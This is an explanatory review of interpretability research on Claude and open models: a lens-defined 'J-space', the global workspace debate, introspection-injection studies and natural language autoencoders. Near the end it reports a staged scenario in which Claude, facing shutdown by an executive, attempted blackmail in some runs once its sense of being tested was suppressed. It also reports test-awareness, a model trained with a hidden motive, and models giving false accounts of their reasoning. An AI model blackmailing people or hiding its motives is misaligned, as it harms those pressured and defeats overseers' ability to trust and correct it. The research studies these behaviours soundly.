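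Another method, the tuned lens, trains a map for each layer to match the model's final prediction. On a question whose hidden step was *Mars* and whose answer was *red*, the tuned lens gave *red* from about 38% of the way through the layers, while the Jacobian lens gave *color*, then *Mars*, then *red*.

Neel Nanda, who leads a language-model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, explains in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026) why it helps to include later output. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it retrieves *basketball* and much else before it is clear which of these will be relevant. *Basketball* is unlikely to be the next word but may well come up later. Nanda notes that versions of the lens restricted to the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens.

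The lists are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. LessWrong users discussing *A global workspace in language models* also reported odd, off-topic words from early layers. From about 38% to 92% of the way through the model, the lists often contain ideas relevant to the text. In the last few layers, they mainly contain predictions of the next token.

### From lens vectors to the J-space

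A model's vocabulary has more tokens than its activation vectors have dimensions, so we can build any activation vector by combining enough lens vectors. The J-space therefore includes only points we can build from a few lens vectors, usually at most 25, in non-negative amounts.

In a plane, the lens vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1) can be combined to reach every point. If we can use only one at a time, the J-space consists of three rays from the origin. The point on these rays nearest to the activation (3, 1) is (3, 0), so the activation's J-space component is (3, 0) and the remainder is (0, 1).

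In this example, the J-space component makes up 90% of the activation's squared length, but in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-space accounts for at most about 10% of the variation in activations, beyond what the same number of random directions would capture. Much of the rest seems to be bookkeeping, such as tracking the loop variable in a program or the first digit of a page range.

### Turning the spider into an ant

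To test whether the model uses an idea in the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues exchange the amounts of two lens vectors in an activation. Let V be the matrix with these two vectors as columns, c the pair of amounts, and σ the operation that swaps them. Then

new h = h + V(σ(c) − c)

If the amount of *spider* is 4 and that of *ant* is 1, the formula subtracts three units of the *spider* vector and adds three of the *ant* vector. Everything perpendicular to the two vectors stays the same. After this swap, the model's answer for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs changed from 8 to 6. A later step must have used the new idea to produce the number of legs, because the model would have written "ant" if the swap had only promoted that word.

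The researchers repeated the test on 50 questions with one hidden step, choosing the replacement at random from the same category. The answer changed to match the replacement in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Swapping the hidden step, *spider* for *ant*, took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answer itself, 8 for 6. This suggests that the model uses the intermediate idea before it has calculated the answer. If the *spider* vector already contained some of the answer, so that replacing it also replaced 8 with 6, both swaps should work at the same depth.

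Nanda considered a related explanation for prompts such as "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". The model might combine a general "Frenchness" with the information that it needs a capital, without identifying France as a separate step. If so, swapping France and swapping Paris should work about equally well. In the middle layers of Claude, swapping the hidden step (France in this example) worked better, so Nanda thinks this explanation is unlikely there.

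Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia also tried the method on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. On two-step questions, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the hidden step. They suspect that their questions were too easy and contained closely related pairs such as France and Paris. The shortcut could still explain Qwen's result, so the evidence for a separate hidden step comes mainly from Claude.

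### Most of the effect from a small part

An idea such as *China* also has representations outside the J-space. To compare these with the J-space representation, the researchers averaged activations over prompts that implied the same idea in different ways, then split the average vector into its J-space component and the rest. They swapped each part separately on 90 questions with a hidden step. They ran a similar test in which the model had to think of an item from a category and name it.

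| | Question with a hidden step | Naming a chosen item |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the vector's variance in the J-space | 10–15% | 6–7% |
| Success when swapping lens vectors | 60% | 88% |
| Success when swapping the J-space component | 61% | 59% |
| Success when swapping the rest | 28% | 5% |
| Success when swapping the rest with the J-space held fixed | 6% | 0% |

The first column counts a success when the matching answer ranked first, and the second when the new item ranked in the top five. In the last row, the researchers kept the relevant J-space amounts at their original values while changing everything else. The drop from 28% to 6% suggests that the rest has its effect mostly by changing the J-space in later layers.

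The comparison somewhat favours the J-space, because the lens selects directions for their effect on output. This selection makes the result for naming an item less surprising, but it explains less of the result for hidden steps, where the swapped word is not the answer and a later step has to use it correctly.

### Planned rhymes and steps in a sum

The J-space can also hold words that the model plans to write later. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," Sonnet 4.5 continued with "Prepared to face the coming fight." The lens already showed *fight* at the start of that line. When the researchers swapped *fight* for *light*, the model ended the line with "morning light", so the planned rhyme influenced the word before it.

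Another prompt gave the model a history of choices between A and B, ending in A, and told it that the last outcome had made it happy or sad. The model had to decide whether to repeat its last choice and then reply with a single letter. At the end of the prompt, the lens showed words such as *repeat* in the happy case and *switch* in the sad one. Swapping the two ideas reversed the choice in both cases. Nanda could not find a good alternative explanation for this result.

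Arithmetic provides a further check because its steps have an order. To solve "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7 =", Opus 4.5 has to compute 21, then 42, then 49. On the lens's list, 21 reached the top about 71% of the way through the layers, 42 about eight percentage points later, and 49 only near the end.

The researchers confirmed this without the lens. They averaged activations from sums with different intermediate results, then added the difference between the averages to one layer at a time. Replacing 21 changed the answer only around 71% of the way through the model's layers, replacing 42 only around 79% of the way through, and replacing 49 only in the last few layers.

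Sonnet 4.5 also used the same number differently depending on which intermediate result it replaced. Replacing 42 with 63 made 70 the top answer, since 63 + 7 = 70. Replacing 21 with 63 made it 133, since 63 × 2 + 7 = 133. But replacing the original 4 or 17 had almost no effect, so the first addition seems to take place outside the J-space. This is compatible with Nikankin and colleagues' finding that neurons in other models combined simple rules to produce sums. Such neurons could calculate each step while the J-space holds the result for the next one.

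The rhyme and arithmetic results did not replicate on Qwen 3.6 27B. Nanda thinks mistakes in the replication or Qwen's weaker abilities are plausible reasons. Other results did replicate, including a test in which an intermediate idea appeared in a different language from the answer. In Claude's version of that test, the prompt asked in Chinese for the opposite of *small*, and the lens showed the English word *big*. Replacing *big* with *long* made Claude write the Chinese word for *long*.

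### One idea, many questions

To test reuse, Gurnee and colleagues asked about France's capital, language and continent, among other things, and made the same swap from *France* to *China* each time. The answers changed to Beijing, Chinese and Asia.

They ran 192 such trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, using four kinds of question for each. The matching answer ranked first in 76 trials (40%) and in 101 (53%) when they doubled the strength of the swap. At normal strength, swaps worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries but in none of the 48 with numbers.

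Swaps failed mostly when the original idea was only weakly present along its lens vector. The model may process small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them along directions other than the lens vectors for the number words. The experiment is good evidence of reuse for countries, but it doesn't show that the J-space works this way for every kind of idea.

### Thinking of a sport, or of lightning

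When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it, the lens showed *Soccer* just before the answer. After they swapped *Soccer* for *Rugby*, the model answered "Rugby". This result is compatible with the secret-number games, in which models had not fixed a choice several turns earlier, because the choice here existed immediately before the answer.

An idea introduced earlier in the text can also influence a later report. The researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked what it detected. While the model processed the question, they added the lens vector for a concept such as *lightning*. In most trials the model named that concept without having written the word earlier in its reply.

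However, the researchers had begun the model's reply with a statement that it had detected a thought. Without any injection, the model's most likely completion was *elephant*, which the lens also showed in the question. The experiment therefore tests which concept the model names, not whether it notices the injection.

The researchers also identified attention heads that copy lens vectors from one position to another especially strongly and accurately. When they removed the top 1% of heads by this measure, the model named the injected concept 9% of the time, down from 54%. Removing the same number of random heads from the same layers did not lower this rate. The concept probably reaches the answer through these heads.

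Claude can hold an idea while it writes about something else. When the model was asked to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, the lens showed *orange*. When it was asked to work out 3² − 2 while copying, the lens showed *nine* and, in later layers, *seven*. Its output contained only the sentence about the painting.

Just mentioning an idea in the prompt brought it into the J-space almost as often as instructing the model to think about it, so what looks like deliberate control may largely be an effect of the mention. Telling the model not to think about the idea made little difference. Calling the idea irrelevant did reduce its presence, so instructions have some effect beyond the mention of a word.

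### What the model can do without it

Some tasks don't depend on the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and replaced *Spanish* with *French* in the model's J-space. The model then answered "French" when asked to name the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in it. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

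The lens showed *Spanish* about equally often in all these tasks. In Lepori and colleagues' terms, the representation in the J-space was deployable for naming the language but inert for continuing the passage. The model must have used other information about the language to write Spanish. The results were similar across eight passages.

A second experiment used text with lines of equal width. Sonnet 4.5 broke its own lines in about the right place, which requires some count of the characters, but the lens showed no numbers. When asked how long the lines were, the model answered "46", and numbers appeared in the lens. When asked for the first letter of that number, it answered "F", for *forty*. Moving the numbers in the J-space from the forties to the sixties changed these answers to "65" and "S", but didn't change where the model broke its lines.

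The J-space can also help the model avoid a word. A sentence about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower implies France. The researchers weakened *France* in the earlier layers of the J-space and asked the model to name either the country or a different one. The model could still name France when asked to, but across 63 such prompts it failed to avoid the implied country about five times as often. Weakening *France* in later layers instead made the model less likely to write the word under either instruction.

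To test the J-space more broadly, the researchers removed the ten strongest lens vectors at each position, across a range of layers, and tested the model on 14 tasks. When they used the widest range of layers, accuracy on questions with a hidden step fell from near-perfect to almost zero. Several other abilities barely changed, including answering multiple-choice exam questions, judging grammar and finding answers in a passage.

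By contrast, without its J-space the model performed well below the intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, at summarising, translating, completing analogies, decoding a simple cipher, writing sonnets and answering general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA. On mathematical word problems, removing the J-space did much less harm when the model wrote out its steps. The context could then hold the intermediate results, much as a private note let a hangman host stick to its secret word.

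Removing directions that promote words might simply make it harder for the model to choose words. Most of the tasks on which it did worse require it to write in its own words, while most of the others only require it to choose an option or quote text. To reduce this problem, the researchers did not remove the directions for the ten tokens that the intact model was most likely to write at each position. The mathematics result also counts against this explanation, because writing out the steps takes more words than giving only the answer.

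The researchers describe tasks that don't need the J-space as automatic and those that do as flexible. But they count recalling a single fact as automatic, even though performance on TriviaQA fell. They also acknowledge that they can't predict which tasks will need the J-space. So the distinction describes their results better than it explains them.

### Ideas without a single word

The lens can only find ideas that have a single token of their own. It represents *blackmail* by the fragment *black*, and "prompt injection" by two separate words. It also doesn't show how ideas are connected, so we can't tell from a list containing *spider*, *legs* and *eight* how the three are related. An idea missing from the list may still be present in the activations.

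The researchers therefore tried another way to find directions for longer words. They had Claude write passages that led up to a particular word, averaged the model's activations just before it, and found the direction that best distinguished that word from others. With these directions, swapping *Tchaikovsky* for *Beethoven* changed the answer about a composer's nationality from "Russian" to "German", which swapping the first fragments of the two names had failed to do. But the new method sometimes gave the final answer too early, as the tuned lens does.

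Qwen's vocabulary includes single tokens for whole Chinese phrases, such as "what does it mean". Nanda, Blank and Bhatia found such phrases in the J-space when the model read ambiguous text, including puns and lines of poetry. When they steered the activations away from these phrases, Qwen more often missed the pun or stopped rhyming. But removing the phrases had little effect, and steering can damage a model in other ways. The researchers regard this as preliminary evidence that the J-space can represent what the model is about to do as well as the ideas it is using.

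Some lens readings are easy to overinterpret. When the model read the amino-acid sequence of a fluorescent protein, the lens showed the protein's biological function, but this protein is so well known that the model could have recognised a memorised sequence. Researchers would need to test unfamiliar proteins to show that the model can infer function.

In another example, Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant in a staged scenario and learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. The lens showed *fake* and *fictional* before the model wrote anything. When the researchers removed the lens vectors for such words, the model called the scenario a test in its reasoning in 3% of runs, down from 71%. The model also attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, compared with none before the removal.

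Nanda points out that the intervention may only have stopped the model from writing that it was in a test. The model's written reasoning becomes part of its context, so leaving out that sentence could itself change the decision. The experiment shows that these directions affect behaviour, but it doesn't separate the effect of an unspoken idea from the effect of writing it down.

### How much of a workspace it is

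The name "global workspace" comes from a theory of human conscious thought, though whether Claude is conscious is a separate question. In this theory, many specialised brain processes work separately and share selected information through a small common channel. The J-space resembles this channel in some ways. For example, the feed-forward parts of the middle layers amplified lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions.

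Its capacity is hard to measure because about 25 lens vectors are active at a time, but several may belong to one idea. When the model read lists of unrelated words, about six of the words it had read were present across the middle layers, and only one or two in any single layer. When the list was 80 animals, nearly all 80 were present after it had read only the first few, so the model was apparently representing the category rather than remembering separate words.

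Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the model settles on one interpretation of an ambiguous input. They blended the input vectors of two country names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". In early layers, the activations changed gradually with the proportions of the blend. From about 38% of the way through the layers, they switched abruptly from one country to the other as the proportions changed. This was measured without the lens, so it is independent evidence that something changes at the depth where the J-space begins.

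The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, had asked for such a test in a draft of their contribution to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They see many parallels with the brain but also important differences. The brain can sustain an idea through loops of activity, while a transformer passes information through its layers only once per token, so it can continue a longer line of thought only by writing tokens and reading them again. They are also unsure whether the J-space has the same kind of capacity limit as human thought.

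The neuroscientist Erik Hoel, who criticises the research in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall*, goes further. *Anthropic's global workvibes theory* reports that he denies the J-space is a workspace at all in the sense of global workspace theory.

In the same collection of commentaries, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long distinguish three claims. The weakest is that the model has a set of representations that it can report and use flexibly. The commentators find strong evidence for this claim. A stronger claim is that these representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and how it affects the rest of the model. The strongest is that this stream connects separate specialised modules, as the theory describes.

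They see signs of a stream but no conclusive evidence. The strong connections of lens vectors may partly reflect how the lens works, since it picks out directions with large effects on output. They would be more convinced if researchers found attention heads that accurately copied a larger part of the J-space. Researchers also don't know how an idea enters the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues can bring line lengths into it by asking about them, but they haven't identified the mechanism responsible.

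## Whether a model's own account of its processes is evidence

People often infer that a model remembers or thinks something because it tells them so. When a chatbot that hosts a game of hangman writes that it has chosen a word, the player assumes that there is a word. The argument behind this assumption runs as follows:

1. The model reports a state, such as having chosen a word.
2. That state caused the report.
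3. Therefore the state exists.

We can check the first premise by reading the output. If the second premise is true, the conclusion follows almost by definition, because a state has to exist to cause anything. The argument therefore depends on whether the state caused the report, and the report alone can't show that. Language models train on a vast amount of text in which people describe their thoughts, so they can write such descriptions with or without a matching state. The hangman hosts, for example, announced a choice they had not made.

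### A correct sum with the wrong explanation

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of components estimates the rough size of the sum, and another works out its last digit. If the estimate is from 88 to 97 and the last digit is 5, the sum must be 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

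That method is a correct way to add, but it isn't how the model added. This is probably because the model learned to explain addition from texts written for people, and learned to add separately, by predicting the answers to sums. The parallel estimates produced the answer but not the explanation, so the second premise fails.

### Planting a concept in the activations

Researchers can test the second premise by changing a model's internal state and checking whether its report changes too. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with nine Claude models. To get a vector for *bread*, Lindsey recorded a model's activations for the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for the same request with other words in place of "bread". Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations, then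 asked whether it detected one and what it was about. In some trials, Lindsey added the vector while the model read the question and answered it.

At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injection and named the right concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never claimed to detect one. An answer counted only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from seeing the concept in its own output. Unlike in the earlier test with *lightning*, where the researchers had already written the detection into the model's reply, the model also had to decide whether there was anything to report.

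Lindsey asked models whether they detected an unexpected thought, because naming an injected concept is weak evidence that a model represents its own state. If researchers push a model towards the word *love* and ask what it is thinking about, it may begin with the stock phrase "I am thinking about" and then write "love" because that is now the most likely next word. The report would be accurate and caused by the injected state, but the model need not have represented anything about that state, which would require what Lindsey calls a metacognitive representation. Answering "yes" when asked about unexpected thoughts seems to require one, since a vector for a concept such as bread does not stand for "yes". Lindsey considers this indirect evidence and did not identify such a representation in the activations.

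### Disowning a word

In another experiment, Lindsey showed a model a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, but filled in the model's reply with an unrelated word such as *bread*. Lindsey then asked whether the model had meant to say that word. Models typically called it an accident. When Lindsey added the *bread* vector to the activations from before the reply, Opus 4.1 more often accepted the word as its own. In one case it made up a reason why bread had come to mind.

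This experiment tests memory for an earlier internal state because the conversation contains the same words with and without the injection. If the model only computed afresh whether *bread* was a likely reply to that text, its verdict would be the same both times. The verdict changed, so it must depend on what the model had computed before the reply, which remains available in the stored keys and values. Normally the text and the weights fully determine these keys and values, so we can't tell whether a model uses its earlier computation or repeats it. The injection changes the stored keys and values but not the text, so the two processes would give different verdicts. Injecting the vector after the reply, during the question about it, had no similar effect.

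The accepted answer is still false because the model never chose to write *bread*. So a planted trace of an intention can influence a later report without making that report true.

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, followed this up with Llama-3.1-70B. They asked the model to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, started its answer with "Haggis is", and later asked it whether someone else had written those words. Across five such topics, it gave "prefilled" a probability of 56% to 99%. They then replaced the stored keys and values for the user's request with those from a request to describe haggis. The probability fell below 1% for four topics and to 16% for the fifth. The swap worked even when they made it after the model had finished the answer, so the model seems to make the comparison only when it has to give a verdict.

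The swapped activations that G. and Lindsey interpret as a stored intention come from a prompt containing the word *haggis*, so they also change which request the model appears to have received. An answer about haggis fits a request to describe haggis, whatever the model intended. The original test is better in this respect because Lindsey also checked whether the model could still copy out the sentence it had read.

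Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) directly tested memory for an injection in *Latent Introspection*. They injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed a fixed first exchange, then stopped the injection before asking the model about it. With a plain prompt, the model's probability of answering "yes" was 0.3% with an injection and 0.2% without. When the prompt included a text arguing that models can access their earlier states, these figures rose to 39.9% and 0.8%. The model can report on a state that is no longer being imposed, but only under some prompts. The same text made Llama-3.3-70B less accurate.

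### A bias towards saying yes

An injection might simply make "yes" more likely, whatever the question. To measure this, researchers compare the scores that the model gives to the two answers:

shift = (score of "yes" − score of "no") with injection − (score of "yes" − score of "no") without

Suppose the difference between the scores rises from −6 to −2 when a model is asked about an injected thought. If it also rises by 4 for a question whose answer is obviously no, the increase is no sign that the model detected anything. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) found such a general shift in Llama 3.1 8B, even for questions about factual impossibilities. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that a general shift explained the whole effect in the small models it tested.

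A bias toward answering "yes" is a weaker explanation for the results from larger models. Lindsey found no increase in "yes" answers to unrelated questions in Claude. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of its coherent answers and Llama in 31.7%, with no false alarms in 30 and 50 control trials respectively. However, at one setting with a strong effect, Qwen also claimed to feel as though it had hands 29% of the time, and agreed 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many other layers, it was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. The bias therefore exists and depends on the wording, but it accounts for only part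 of the effect at the best settings.

Researchers can avoid the problem by asking a model where a concept was injected instead of whether one was. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, injected a concept at one of ten marked positions in a text and asked three open models to name the position or answer "none". The models named the right position in 44%, 54% and 66% of trials on average, where guessing among the positions would give 10%. A general push towards "yes" could not make a model choose position 6 over position 7. Random vectors of the same length did not produce this result, so the size of the disturbance doesn't explain it either.

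These percentages overstate how well the models would do on ordinary concepts, because the researchers kept the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials. False alarms were also common in some versions. When the position labels were digits in shuffled order, the Llama model correctly answered "none" in only 13% of runs without an injection.

The study's causal evidence is more convincing. Zou and colleagues found one or two attention heads in each model that help select the position. When they redirected these heads to a different position, that position became the most frequent answer. The model's report therefore depends on where these heads attend, which is the kind of link the second premise requires.

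Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, studied the process behind the yes-or-no answer in Gemma 3 27B. For 23.3% of the pairs of easily detected concepts they tested, the model reported an injection both when they added the difference between the two concept vectors and when they subtracted it. This suggests that these vectors don't work only by pushing the model along a single "yes" direction, since reversing them would then push it towards "no".

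The researchers traced part of the process to features in the feed-forward layers. These features, called "gates", normally promote the answer "no". Injected concepts activate many earlier features, which suppress the gates. When they restored the gates' normal activity during an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%.

### Noticing something and guessing what it is

A model might detect that something is unusual and then guess its content. Lederman and Mahowald found strong evidence of guessing. Qwen reported an injection but named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and in 74.8% of those cases it said "apple". Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply, while correct ones came later, after an average of 43 words for the layer with the longest delay. When the researchers injected the concept only while Qwen read the prompt, it detected the injection about as often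 as when the injection continued during the reply, but it mentioned the right concept much less often if the injection was in the later layers. This suggests that the continued injection often supplies the right word, as in the example with *love*, without the model recognising the concept.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that some information about the injected concept remains after the injection is removed. They had the model choose the concept from a numbered list of nine in shuffled order. Perfect choices would give log₂ 9, or about 3.17, bits of information about the concept. The best prompt gave 1.66 bits, measured at a layer near the end of the model. At that layer, the model picked *programming* almost every time it was the right answer but never picked *cats* or *bread*. Shuffling the list rules out the explanation that the model was simply more likely to write the concept's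 name. But the researchers accept that the injected concept may just have stayed active and made its entry in the list stand out, without the model representing that anyone had injected it.

Even when a model correctly reports that its activations were changed, it may only be detecting that something is unusual. The original experiment couldn't distinguish these possibilities, because both descriptions were true in exactly the same trials. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) separated them by adding trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, but nothing was injected. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported these as injections too. When offered "the text was manipulated" as a third answer, the models still couldn't reliably tell the two cases apart.

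Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be detecting irregularities in general. They point out that a program could print "my activations were altered" whenever a number exceeded a threshold. Its reports would be reliable, but nobody would call this self-examination. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internal change is a form of introspection if the change causes the report internally and the report doesn't directly translate the change.

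This disagreement matters less to the argument from self-report than it seems. A prompt about an obsession also changes the activations, so a model that wrongly reports an injection after such a prompt may still be responding to its internal state. The second premise can hold for the modest claim that something unusual is present, but not yet for the claim that someone planted a particular thought. Models that process images make a similar mistake about a concept's source, often reporting an injected concept as something visible in the picture (*Did I See It or Think It?*, 2026).

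### Learned talk about minds

Training can also teach a model what to say about itself. Before its training as an assistant, Gemma 3 27B claimed to detect an injected thought in 42.3% of trials where there was none, and about as often when there was one. Those claims must come from what the model learned about how such conversations go. Macar and colleagues found that in another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, false alarms fell to about zero only after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and not after training on good answers alone.

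Learned denials are no more trustworthy. Developers often train models to refuse certain requests, and this training seems to make the models deny having internal states too. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction associated with refusal from Gemma's activations, its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. In Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' experiment, the signal for "yes" was strong several layers before the output and then weakened. A model may therefore answer "no" even when it contains information that would justify answering "yes".

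A model's report can be accurate even if the model has no access to the state it describes. In earlier experiments, models learned from examples to predict labels that researchers had computed by applying a probe to the models' own activations. Singh and colleagues showed that simple classifiers could predict the labels equally well from the words of the text alone. When they trained the probe on shuffled labels, so that its output no longer matched the meaning of the text, the models did little better than always giving the most common answer.

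### Translating activations into text

Instead of asking a model about itself, researchers can train a second model to describe its activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), published in May, presents a method that uses three copies of the same language model:

1. The first copy, whose weights stay fixed, reads a text, and software saves one activation vector, h.
2. The second copy, the verbalizer, receives h and writes a description in ordinary language.
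3. The third copy, the reconstructor, receives only the description and produces a vector, ĥ.

Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a small error, ‖h − ĥ‖², and adjusts the reconstructor to reduce that error further. In an open version for Qwen3-8B, described in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the verbalizer writes eight descriptions of each activation, and training favours those that allow better reconstruction. Training was unstable when the verbalizer and reconstructor began as exact copies. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), the developers therefore first trained both on activations paired with Claude's summaries of the preceding text.

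The verbalizer's description depends on the activation by design, but training does not check whether the description is true. Suppose the verbalizer writes "Paris" whenever the activation represents Rome, and the reconstructor learns to turn "Paris" into the vector for Rome. The reconstruction error is zero even though the description is always wrong. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) tested for such private codes in an artificial setting where the truth was known. Verbalizers and reconstructors trained together consistently developed these codes, and their reconstructions relied on false wording.

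A description can also get details wrong even when it is broadly right. In one of Anthropic's examples, the verbalizer's description of a text included a quotation, "Wearing my white jacket", that was not in the text. Anyone can catch such an error by reading the text, but a false description of the model's reasoning is much harder to catch. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across descriptions and tries to confirm them with other methods.

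The descriptions indicated that Claude suspected a test on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, but in less than 1% of real conversations. Randomly invented descriptions would not produce such a difference. However, the verbalizer is a version of Claude, so if the activation represents only that a problem looks artificial, the verbalizer might add the conclusion that it is a test, much as a powerful probe can learn a task by itself. Even a correct description would show only that the information can be decoded. Unlike the swaps in the J-space, it would not show that the information affects what Claude does.

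Anthropic also tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that it had trained to have a hidden motive. Automated or human investigators tried to identify the motive behind the model's odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. Without access to the training data, they succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the descriptions and in less than 3% with other tools. Because the researchers knew the right answer, the result is good evidence that the descriptions contain true information about a model, though the investigators failed most of the time.

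Anthropic has also used the method in safety audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before their release. But the verbalizer generates hundreds of tokens for every activation, so Anthropic considers it impractical to run on every token of a long transcript or to use for large-scale monitoring during training.
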